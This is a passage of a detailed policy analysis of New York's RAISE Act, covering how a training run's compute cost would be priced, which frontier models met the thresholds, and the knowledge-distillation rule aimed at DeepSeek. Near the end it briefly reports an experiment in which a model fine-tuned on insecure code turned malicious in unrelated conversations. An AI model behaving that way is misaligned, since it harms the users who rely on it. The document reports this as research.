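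Under the rule, a start-up planning its first large run would have had to estimate its compute cost in advance, by multiplying the computing it expected to use by cloud prices at the start of training, and then check whether the result would take it over the limits. After version B, the act no longer required this estimate, although its definition of compute cost still used prices from the start of training.

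Two changes in version B shifted the act's focus away from training and towards what happens afterwards. First, a company new to frontier models had no duties until it had trained one. If someone had stolen its first model during training, the company would not have had to report the theft, because only large developers had to report incidents and it was not yet one. Second, version B deleted "creation" from the definition of critical harm, which had covered harm from a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a frontier model.

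The rule would have applied to each company only once, before it trained its first model above the limits, but it could have covered established companies as well as start-ups. In spring 2025, xAI's Grok-3 was the only publicly known model above 10^26 operations. If the public estimates were right, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not yet trained a model above the limits, and each would have needed to file a protocol before doing so. Some of them might have crossed the line before the act could have taken effect, so the number of companies affected would have depended heavily on the date.

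### The votes

By June the sponsors had little time left, as the session was due to end on June 12. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported that Republicans in Congress were also seeking a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. More than 50 New York legislators had signed a letter opposing the ban.

Both houses passed version B on June 12. The Senate's Rules Committee approved it 20–0 and the full Senate 58–1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The Assembly then substituted the Senate's bill for its own copy and passed it the same day, by a vote that Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives as 119–22. Mowshowitz's breakdown by party adds up to the same totals:

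| | Democrats, for and against | Republicans, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 37–1 | 21–0 |
| Assembly | 95–0 | 24–22 |

Almost all the votes against the bill came from Assembly Republicans, who split nearly in half. The sponsors had already removed the audits, the whistleblower rules and the percentage fines. Those concessions may have won some votes, but neither house voted on the original bill, so there is no earlier count to show how many.

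The legislature passed the bill despite lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz. Mowshowitz wrote that the firm had circulated a memo against the bill before the votes and had reportedly called members.

The Chamber of Progress complained that the legislature had rushed the bill. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* said this seemed false, since Transformer had first covered the bill in January. Mowshowitz added that the bill had been public for months and that members had debated it on the floor. The complaint is fairer if it concerns the final wording, which legislators and companies had only three days to read. The $5 million floor for distilled models and the phrase "final training run" first appeared in the Senate's text in that version.

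## How would the cost of a training run have been calculated?

Under the signed text, a model's compute cost was an estimate at market prices that could differ a lot from what the developer had paid. The New York State Senate's final print defined it as the cost of the computing used in "the final training run", at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". A developer would have multiplied the hours its chips ran by an hourly price. At typical 2025 prices, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the $100 million test would probably have excluded none of the models that outsiders then estimated to be above the compute threshold.

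### What belongs to the final training run

The definition covers only the cost of computing, so it excludes salaries, office rent and payments for data. Published estimates of "training cost" often cover more. For example, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) includes staff as well as hardware and energy, so its estimate can be higher than the act's figure for the same model. The act doesn't mention electricity or cooling, but a cloud company's hourly price already covers them.

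The largest omission is experiments. Before a company trains the model it will release, it tests ideas in smaller runs, generates data and trains models that it then abandons. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which around $500 million went to final runs.

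The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but the difference between research spending and the cost of final runs is large enough to matter. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year, while the final runs for all its models together cost only about $27 million. MiniMax spent $141 million, and its final runs cost about $32 million. If the act had counted experiments, a company could have reached $100 million without training a very large model. But the narrow definition, which leaves experiments out, makes a developer look much smaller than it is.

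It is harder to tell whether failed runs count. If a run crashes and the engineers restart it from a saved copy, the hours before the crash helped to train the finished model and presumably count. If they discard everything and start again, only the second attempt is "final". Often engineers discard only part of the work, such as the last week of training, and the definition has no rule for this.

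The act also has no rule for data made by other models. A developer may run an existing model for weeks to write practice problems or sample answers for a new one. Denain and Wu treat this work as separate from the final training run, which is also the natural reading of the act. A developer could then have spent more on better data and less on training, and the data spending would not have counted toward the compute cost.

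The most serious gap concerns reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored on the results. Suppose a company uses just over 10^26 operations to pre-train a model, at a cost of $95 million, and then spends $20 million on reinforcement learning. The act covers the model if both stages belong to the final training run, since the total cost is then $115 million, but not if only one stage counts.

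The first reading is the most sensible one, since the model a company releases is the product of both stages. Denain and Wu count it that way. Epoch AI also treats DeepSeek-R1 as the same model as DeepSeek-V3 in its projections, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But a company's lawyers could use the word "final" to argue against this reading, particularly if the company did the later training months after the original training and sold the result under a new name. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the later training used between 1% and 30% as much computing as the original model. That stage alone would rarely have cost $100 million at the time.

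Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, which keeps the chips less busy than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, and they use an even lower range in an appendix to their article. As developers shift towards reinforcement learning, compute cost should rise faster than the operation count.

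### Whose prices, and on what date

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and their prices for the same chip vary widely. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on the website of the rental marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12.29 an hour for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists offers as low as $1.49 an hour, and Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 an hour per chip.

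The act called for an "average" of such prices without explaining how to calculate it. An unweighted average of list prices would give a tiny company as much weight as Amazon. Weighting by sales would be more realistic, but cloud companies don't publish what each customer rents. Several firms now produce price indexes, and a developer could reasonably have picked one. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a published weighted average that combines prices from large clouds, smaller specialist clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. Some of the prices used in the index are private.

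Advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. Completed rentals at specialist clouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. Part of the gap may be because the two measures cover different companies and periods. The act's word "published" suggests using the advertised price, which would have raised the calculated cost of the same training run.

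Large developers rarely pay the advertised price for computing. A company that wants 50,000 chips for four months negotiates, and one that owns its chips pays no rent. The act priced all computing at the market average, regardless of what the developer paid. This seems a good choice, because otherwise two companies could train identical models and only the one that paid more would be covered.

Owning the chips may also save less than one would expect. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 on xAI's own computers in two ways. It multiplied 246 million chip-hours by an H100 rental price of about $2 an hour, and it separately added up electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Both methods gave $490 million. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74, the same chip-hours would come to $674 million under the act's method, although xAI's own expenses would not have changed.

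The starting date fixed the price for the whole run. A developer could look up the price before the run began, and later price changes would not affect whether the law covered its model. But the law could treat two identical models differently if their developers started training a few months apart. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A run of 50 million chip-hours would have cost $85 million at the October price and about $118 million at the March price.

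### The arithmetic

Outsiders seldom know how many chip-hours a developer used, so they usually work from the number of operations. Denain and Wu set out the method, which in words is:

cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour actually achieved × price per chip-hour

The H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40% of top speed, each performs about 396 trillion operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

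The two tests coincide at a price of about $1.42 per chip-hour ($100 million divided by 70 million chip-hours). The cost test excludes training runs only when the price is below that.

If a new chip does twice as much work for the same $2 an hour, the run needs only 35 million chip-hours and costs $70 million. The model gets the same amount of training and is presumably just as capable, but the act no longer covers it.

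The assumed efficiency of 40% affects the cost as much as the hourly price does. With Denain and Wu's ranges of 15% to 35% for efficiency and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for price, 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $562 million. On those assumptions the cost is always above $100 million, so the cost test never excludes a model that meets the compute test. Their efficiency range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, so it is a little pessimistic for an American developer. A run at 57% efficiency would need only about 49 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost just under $100 million. Dividing Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 by its estimate of the chip-hours implies roughly that efficiency. Both estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but they suggest that an efficient developer's cost could have been close to the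 threshold.

In the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, Jack Clark's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations came up. That is half the $140 million calculated here, and it matches the cost of running H100s at top speed the whole time at $2.50 an hour each. Clark may have left out the time lost when chips run below top speed. If so, SB 1047's cost condition was weaker than it seemed.

Developers can also speed up a chip by training with shorter numbers. For models trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu use a top speed of 1,513 trillion operations a second instead of 989 trillion. At 40% of that speed and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $92 million. The compute threshold counted operations on short and long numbers equally, so such a model would have met the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Only one model in Denain and Wu's sample used this format, but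 a developer could have used it to get under $100 million without waiting for a new chip.

### Prices in late 2026

The act used rental prices for computing, which rose even though people had expected computing to get cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting chips went up during the year, while a price war pushed down the price of using AI models. New chips did become better value. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

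By then many developers were using Nvidia's B200, whose top speed is about 2,250 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. Sources differ widely on the rental price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts it at $9.52 an hour on November 28. A week later, Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gave $8.92 from the index firm Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis.

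| Chip | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $119 million |
| H100 | $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $165 million |
| H100 | $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $192 million |
| H100 | $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | $248 million |
| H100 | $5.97 (Amazon's prepaid blocks, October 2026) | $419 million |
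| B200 | $6.62 (SemiAnalysis, December 2026) | $204 million |
| B200 | $8.92 (Ornn, December 2026) | $275 million |
| B200 | $9.52 (EconoTimes, November 2026) | $294 million |

Every figure is above $100 million, so at these prices the cost test would have excluded no model over 10^26 operations. Using the newer chip doesn't lower the cost, because its rent is higher by a larger proportion than its speed. Critics had feared that cheaper computing would let ever larger models escape the law, but this was a more distant prospect at the end of 2026 than when the legislature passed the bill. If New York had kept the test, the law's continued coverage of these models would have depended on the chip shortage.

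An efficient developer could still have stayed below the act's cost threshold. A B200's top speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, and a run that achieved 45% of that speed would need about 13.7 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations. Those hours would cost $91 million at SemiAnalysis's price and $122 million at Ornn's, so whether the act applied would have depended on which index the developer chose.

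Prices could also fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in late November. The TechCrunch report found little sign of it in the rental indexes. Over three months, Ornn's index had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 and SemiAnalysis's from $5.52 to $6.62. For 16-bit training, B200 rents would have to fall to about $3.24 an hour before the cost test made any difference.

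### Which real models passed

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. It had numerical estimates for 25 of them, and only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. Epoch put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but called that figure speculative and thought the true value might be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It had no numerical estimate for the other eight models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

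The same list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. But in a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The lowest of those figures give 86 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% of the chips' top speed. The highest give 5.6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 could have stayed below the threshold only if the run was small and the chips performed poorly. Epoch's list based its lower number on the model's test scores, which may understate the compute because GPT-4.5 was known for scoring worse than its size suggested. The hardware evidence seems better, and Epoch later moved the model above the threshold.

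In the table, a cost marked "formula" assumes H100s at $2 an hour and 40% of top speed.

| Model | Operations | Compute cost | Over 10^26? | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million (formula) | No | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | $73 million (formula) | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores, over 10^26 from hardware | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Probably | Yes |
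| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | $210 million (formula) | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $650 million (formula) | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Yes | Yes |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the bill, so at the time of the vote one model had clearly passed both tests and two more may have. No model in the table clearly passed the compute test but failed the cost test, which was the outcome people worried about. If GPT-4.5 used fewer than 10^26 operations, it was the only model with a split result, passing the cost test but failing the compute test.

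Whether OpenAI was a large developer would have depended on GPT-4.5. The aggregate spending test counted only money spent on frontier models, and GPT-4o and OpenAI's other known models were well under the compute threshold. If GPT-4.5 was also under it, none of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would have counted, and OpenAI would not yet have been a large developer.

The public count has barely changed since. The three models that CSIS counted in May 2026 were very likely Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and all three also cost more than $100 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, but still only hundreds of millions of dollars.

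These figures surely miss a good deal because developers have become so secretive. Epoch's trend page shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, and it would be surprising if none of the main models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in 2026 had passed both tests. The count of three includes only what outsiders can support with evidence.

### Who could have checked

The developer would have calculated the cost itself. Zvi Mowshowitz called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was generous to let the developer do the calculation, but it is less sure that the definition was clear, because a developer could have called many different prices average.

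Nobody would have routinely checked the figure, since the sponsors had dropped the yearly cost report. The signed text did not require developers to keep a record of what a model cost. Its ban on false statements applied to documents the act required, which did not include cost estimates.

The attorney general could still have sued a company for ignoring the act, but would have had to prove that it was a large developer. Cloud invoices and chip logs would have established the number of chip-hours fairly well, so the dispute would have been over the price per chip-hour and which hours belonged to the final run. The state could have relied on the word "reasonably" against a company that used the cheapest offer on the internet, but probably not against one that chose the lower of two reputable price indexes.

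Outside estimates could prompt such a case but would hardly be enough to win it. Epoch AI considers even its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, so an estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations is consistent with anything from 0.7 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. Its "likely" estimates may be off by a factor of ten and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Stock-market filings are more reliable, but MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total research computing, from which Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs.

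The method of calculating cost would not have mattered much for the biggest companies. xAI could not have argued that a $490 million run cost $100 million or less. The doubtful cases would have been companies with training runs just above 10^26 operations, and a mistake there would have left out a model already well behind the frontier.

### A fixed sum in dollars

The signed text did not adjust the $100 million threshold for inflation, so the figure would have stayed fixed until the legislature changed it. With inflation at 3% a year, $100 million would be worth about $86 million in today's money after five years and $74 million after ten. Inflation alone would slowly have brought more models under the act.

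Changes in the price of computing could easily have outweighed that effect. If rental prices eventually follow the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch finds in new chips, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $140 million to about $19 million over five years, in constant dollars. A model would then need about 4.5 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, or about 5.2 × 10^26 to reach a threshold adjusted for inflation. The adjustment would have made the act slightly narrower, but most of the narrowing would have come from cheaper chips.

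## Why did the act cover distilled models, and which ones would it have caught?

A developer can stay under a limit of 10^26 operations by training a small model on the answers of a large one. The signed text therefore counted some distilled models as frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, a twentieth of the usual figure. The sponsors had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. But a developer had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total, so the rule would mostly have applied to the smaller models of companies that the act already covered, and not to the DeepSeek models that prompted it.

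### How a small model learns from a large one

Distillation uses a model that already works well, called the teacher, to train a second model, called the student. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary pre-training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to a target, the token that actually came next in real text, whereas in distillation the teacher supplies the target.

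The older method uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the untrained student gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. The training program measures the gap with a formula:

loss = −Σ p × ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The student's loss is 0.75. The program adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss, which reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the two sets of probabilities match. Real text would only have shown that the next word was Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, so the student gets more information from each example.

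In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) traces distillation to Google researchers who designed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner leads a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to be on OpenAI's board. She says developers now often use distillation to create training data. They send the teacher many questions, collect its written answers and train the student to reproduce the good ones. Anyone who can buy access to the teacher can do this, but usually only someone who holds its parameters can see all its probabilities.

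Distillation takes less compute partly because the student is smaller. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the operations for the same text. Using the teacher's answers saves more, because the student can train directly on solutions that worked, whereas teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning uses compute on many failed attempts.

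Guo, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1* that they could transfer the strong reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models. They used about 800,000 examples, but a project called Light-R1 reproduced one of the smaller models with only 79,000 of R1's answers, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to repeat the work. If each answer was 8,000 tokens long and the smaller model had 32 billion parameters, training on all of them once would take about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A single A100 chip at full speed could do that in less than a week.

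That figure leaves out the student's pre-training. A blank model can't learn to reason from 79,000 answers, so developers start with a model that they or someone else has already trained on an enormous amount of text. Distillation also can't fully copy a model. Toner told the senators that it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, and that public information doesn't show how much it has helped Chinese companies. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American companies.

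### The accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply. By the end of the month, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train R1 (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). The New York bill appeared two months later. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the sponsors did not want a law that applied only to the first companies to build such models while others, "especially overseas", introduced similar risks. He also said that offering a model through an app store in New York would be enough of a connection to the state.

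DeepSeek's papers give a different account of where its models came from. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) says the company distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its own R1 series. Guo and colleagues add that DeepSeek pre-trained V3's base version on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The researchers say they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training.

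The company repeated its denial when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders could not check. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not rule out copying but thought, based on other laboratories' results, that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed it. That makes the denial more believable, though DeepSeek may still have copied OpenAI's examples without needing to.

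In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI made a new accusation that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models and train its next generation on them (Taipei Times, 2026). Anthropic published more detail. Toner reports that it identified over 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies do this. That evidence mostly concerns models later than V3 and R1, so DeepSeek's account of those two could also be true.

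### What the rule required

The final print from the New York State Senate defines knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A model distilled this way counted as a frontier model only if the larger model met the main test of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the smaller model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. Several of these conditions were hard to apply.

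Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer. Both methods of distillation fit that description, but reinforcement learning doesn't. A developer could have a frontier model score a smaller model's attempts and train the smaller model on those scores. The smaller model might gain a lot this way, but the rule probably would not have applied because the frontier model supplied no answers to copy.

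DeepSeek's training on web pages that contained OpenAI's answers is harder to classify. Read literally, the rule would cover it, because DeepSeek was using another model's output to train its own. But engineers usually call pre-training "self-supervised" rather than distillation, and the rule's wording, "applying" distillation to a frontier model, suggests that the developer had to do it on purpose.

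The act also did not define how to compare the sizes of two models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Compared with a teacher that has 400 billion parameters and uses them all, V3 is larger in total parameters but much smaller in parameters used per token. American companies seldom publish these numbers for their best models. The rule also covered only students smaller than their teachers, so a company that trained a new, bigger model on its old model's answers would not have been distilling under the act.

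"Similar or equivalent capabilities" was even vaguer, because the act named no tests and didn't specify how closely the two models had to match. Bores described a student model whose performance was as broad as the original's. That would leave out a specialist that matched its teacher only in mathematics or only in biology, although the biology model might be the kind that worries people.

The cost condition was also ambiguous. Bores spoke of spending $5 million "in that process", meaning the distillation, but the text referred to the compute cost "for such model". It defined compute cost by the model's final training run, which would normally include pre-training. The two readings can give very different costs. DeepSeek-AI put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The training that came after pre-training and an extension for longer texts took only 5,000 chip-hours,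 or $10,000, and distillation was just part of that training.

The wording favors counting the whole training run, and the rule would hardly ever have applied otherwise. But the act did not make clear whether a developer who distilled a frontier model into another company's pre-trained open model had to count that company's spending. Counting it could have meant that a student project costing a few hundred dollars met the $5 million threshold, while excluding it could have let a developer avoid the threshold by starting from somebody else's model. Excluding it seems the more natural reading, because the act had "the person doing the training" assess the cost.

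### Which models would have counted

The table applies the rule to five cases, assuming that each student model is smaller than its teacher and about as capable. For DeepSeek, this is a generous assumption that makes the rule more likely to apply.

| Model | Did its teacher meet the main test? | Did it cost over $5 million? | Frontier model? | Duties for its developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's $20 million student of its own $300 million frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
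| The same laboratory's $50,000 student | Yes | No | No | None for this model |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Apparently not | Yes, narrowly | No | No |
| An $8 million student of a distilled model | No | Yes | No | None for this model |
| A startup's only model, a $6 million student of a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The large laboratories often distill their own models. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which are distilled from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. MultiState lists OpenAI's o3-mini as another distilled model. Whether the rule covered either would have depended on the number of operations used to train the larger model and the cost of that training, which the companies had not published.

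A company that had trained such a teacher was already a large developer, because the teacher alone had cost more than $100 million. The rule would have required the company to prepare a safety and security protocol for the student too, and to report incidents involving it. That is reasonable, because a student about as capable as its teacher can do about as much harm, and its lower price may attract more users.

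Some of these distilled models would have cost close to the $5 million limit. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model with 120 billion parameters, at 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. The paper does not say that OpenAI distilled the model, but the figure suggests roughly what a laboratory's smaller model costs. The computing would cost $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, below the limit, and $5.75 million at the October 2026 average of $2.74, above it.

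DeepSeek-V3 met the $5 million test if GPU time was priced above about $1.79 an hour, but its teacher did not meet the compute requirement, so the act would not have covered V3 as a distilled model. By DeepSeek's account, the teacher was one of its own R1 models, which was built on the same base as V3, was no larger, and used far fewer than 10^26 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

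Bores believed that V3's teacher was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and said that V3 would not have counted because o1 had also taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The dispute over whose answers DeepSeek used therefore doesn't affect whether the act would have covered V3. R1 would not have counted either. Training it cost only $294,000 on top of the base model, according to Scientific American, and its teacher was apparently too small whether DeepSeek's denial or OpenAI's accusation is true.

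### Would the rule have reached a future DeepSeek?

Bores said the rule was for "a DeepSeek like thing in the future", distilled from a model above the limits. Such a case was more plausible by 2026, since American companies had probably trained more models above the limits. But the signed text placed duties only on large developers, and a developer whose only frontier model cost $5.6 million would have been $94.4 million short of the $100 million threshold.

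To become a large developer, DeepSeek would have needed 18 models that cost as much as V3, all distilled from frontier models. Bores did a similar calculation for Labenz and got 20 models at $5 million each. A company spending $30 million on each distilled model would have become a large developer with its fourth. The final training runs that Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax cost about $32 million altogether. Even if MiniMax had distilled every one of those models from a frontier model, and each had cost over $5 million, it would have been less than a third of the way to the threshold.

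Labenz asked what would be lost if the sponsors deleted the rule, and Bores answered that the act would then not cover anything like DeepSeek. Labenz later suggested a narrower purpose, to catch companies that work on a large scale but use distillation to keep each model below the main test, and Bores agreed. The text fits the narrower purpose fairly well but not the broader one of covering anything like DeepSeek. DeepSeek alarmed people because it said it had spent so little, and a company that distilled cheaply stayed outside the act.

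Reports of the rule's purpose tended to miss that, on DeepSeek's published costs, the signed text would not have covered the company. When Governor Hochul proposed a replacement text without the rule, Issie Lapowsky wrote in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* that the sponsors had meant the rule to keep companies like DeepSeek within the law's reach. An anonymous source complained to Lapowsky that the governor's side had "let China off the hook". The replacement did remove a way of covering Chinese companies.

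The act would also have been hard to enforce. John Eden, in *New York's RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Burgher Gray, points out that the attorney general has no practical way to get records or penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. The state would also have struggled to prove which model the developer had used as a teacher and that the teacher had exceeded both limits. American companies have logs that could help identify the teacher, as Anthropic's report suggests, but they would have had to give the state details of their own training to show that it had exceeded the limits.

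### Students of students

The rule applied only to models distilled directly from a model that met the main test. Suppose a laboratory trains a very large model that meets the test, distills it into a medium-sized one for $20 million, and then distills that into a small one for $8 million. The medium-sized model counts as a frontier model, but the small one doesn't, even if it is nearly as good.

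A limit like this makes sense because without it, the act could have covered a model's descendants through any number of generations, and developers would have had to know the full ancestry of every model whose answers they used. But a laboratory could have used the limit to avoid the rule by putting a cheap intermediate model between its frontier model and the product it wanted to sell. The text didn't address this workaround, though the product would probably have lost some ability at each step, and a court might have treated the two steps as one.

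Distillation can involve several models in different roles. Light-R1's developers first trained it on R1's answers, then trained it again on about 3,000 of the questions that a distilled version of R1 often got wrong. The distilled model helped choose the questions, but R1 still supplied the answers. If R1 had been a frontier model, the rule could have treated it as the teacher, however many other models took part.

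### Did the rule trap startups?

Eden calls the rule a "knowledge distillation trap". According to the alert, a startup with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation would have to write and maintain safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people, and a $1 million fine could threaten its existence.

The startup in the example would not have had to do any of this. Its model might have been a frontier model if the company had spent slightly more, since the rule required a cost above $5 million. But with $30 million in capital, the company could not have spent over $100 million on frontier models. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, published by another law firm, Hunton, when the bill passed, correctly describes the act as applying to large developers and includes the $100 million condition in their definition.

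Eden's mistake seems to come from combining the two versions of the act. The distillation rule and the harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries are in the signed text, while the $1 million fine and the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers are in the replacement. The alert says that the act applies to large developers and that the startup is nowhere near the revenue threshold, which should have been enough to show that the act did not apply. A startup of this size would not have to write a protocol under either version.

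The AI Alliance had raised a similar concern in June 2025, warning of obligations on developers who "build AI derived from frontier models". But a startup that spent $6 million on each distilled frontier model would not have become a large developer until its 17th.

The only real way for a small company to acquire the duties was to buy all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model from its developer. If the developer kept none, the buyer became the large developer, whatever it had spent on training. A startup that bought a $6 million distilled model outright from Google would have had to comply. Such sales would have been rare, because companies usually license their models or let people download them, and they keep rights in both cases.

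### What the $5 million floor changed

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's top speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A lot of training, including that for most experiments and small products, therefore fell below the floor.

The floor made no difference to the hedge fund in the example from a reader of Mowshowitz's analysis, whose intern cheaply distilled Meta's Behemoth. The fund's other models were not frontier models, so it had no duties either way. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth was also only about half of 10^26 operations, in which case the intern's model had no qualifying teacher. (The reader did say that the example depended on Behemoth being above the threshold.)

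The example works if the intern is at OpenAI or Google and distills one of the company's own frontier models. The New York State Senate's original print set no minimum threshold for distilled models, and its definition of "deploy" included using a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. So the company would have needed a protocol before using the intern's model even to sort customer emails, whether or not anyone outside the company had access to it.

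The floor spared companies that paperwork, but it also exempted models that were about as capable as frontier models and cheaper to make, because a student counts as distilled only if its capabilities are similar to its teacher's. Labenz mentioned an experiment in which researchers spent about $25 fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. That experiment wasn't distillation, but it suggests that a low training cost is poor evidence that a model is safe.

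The signed text had a partial safeguard. A large developer's protocol had to describe how it would test whether someone could use its frontier model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The company that made the teacher would have had to consider distillation by others, including developers with no duties of their own. But "another frontier model" again meant one above the limits, so the requirement did not clearly extend to students that cost less than $5 million.

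The rule would have caught very few models at first. Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI chatbot, how many existing models were $5 million distillations, and it answered that there were probably none, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. For 2029, it predicted that about six American companies would be training frontier models and six more would be making distillations above $5 million, starting with Cohere and perhaps then Databricks or Perplexity. These are a chatbot's guesses and deserve little weight. Those six distillers would also have had to spend over $100 million on frontier models before the act required anything of them.

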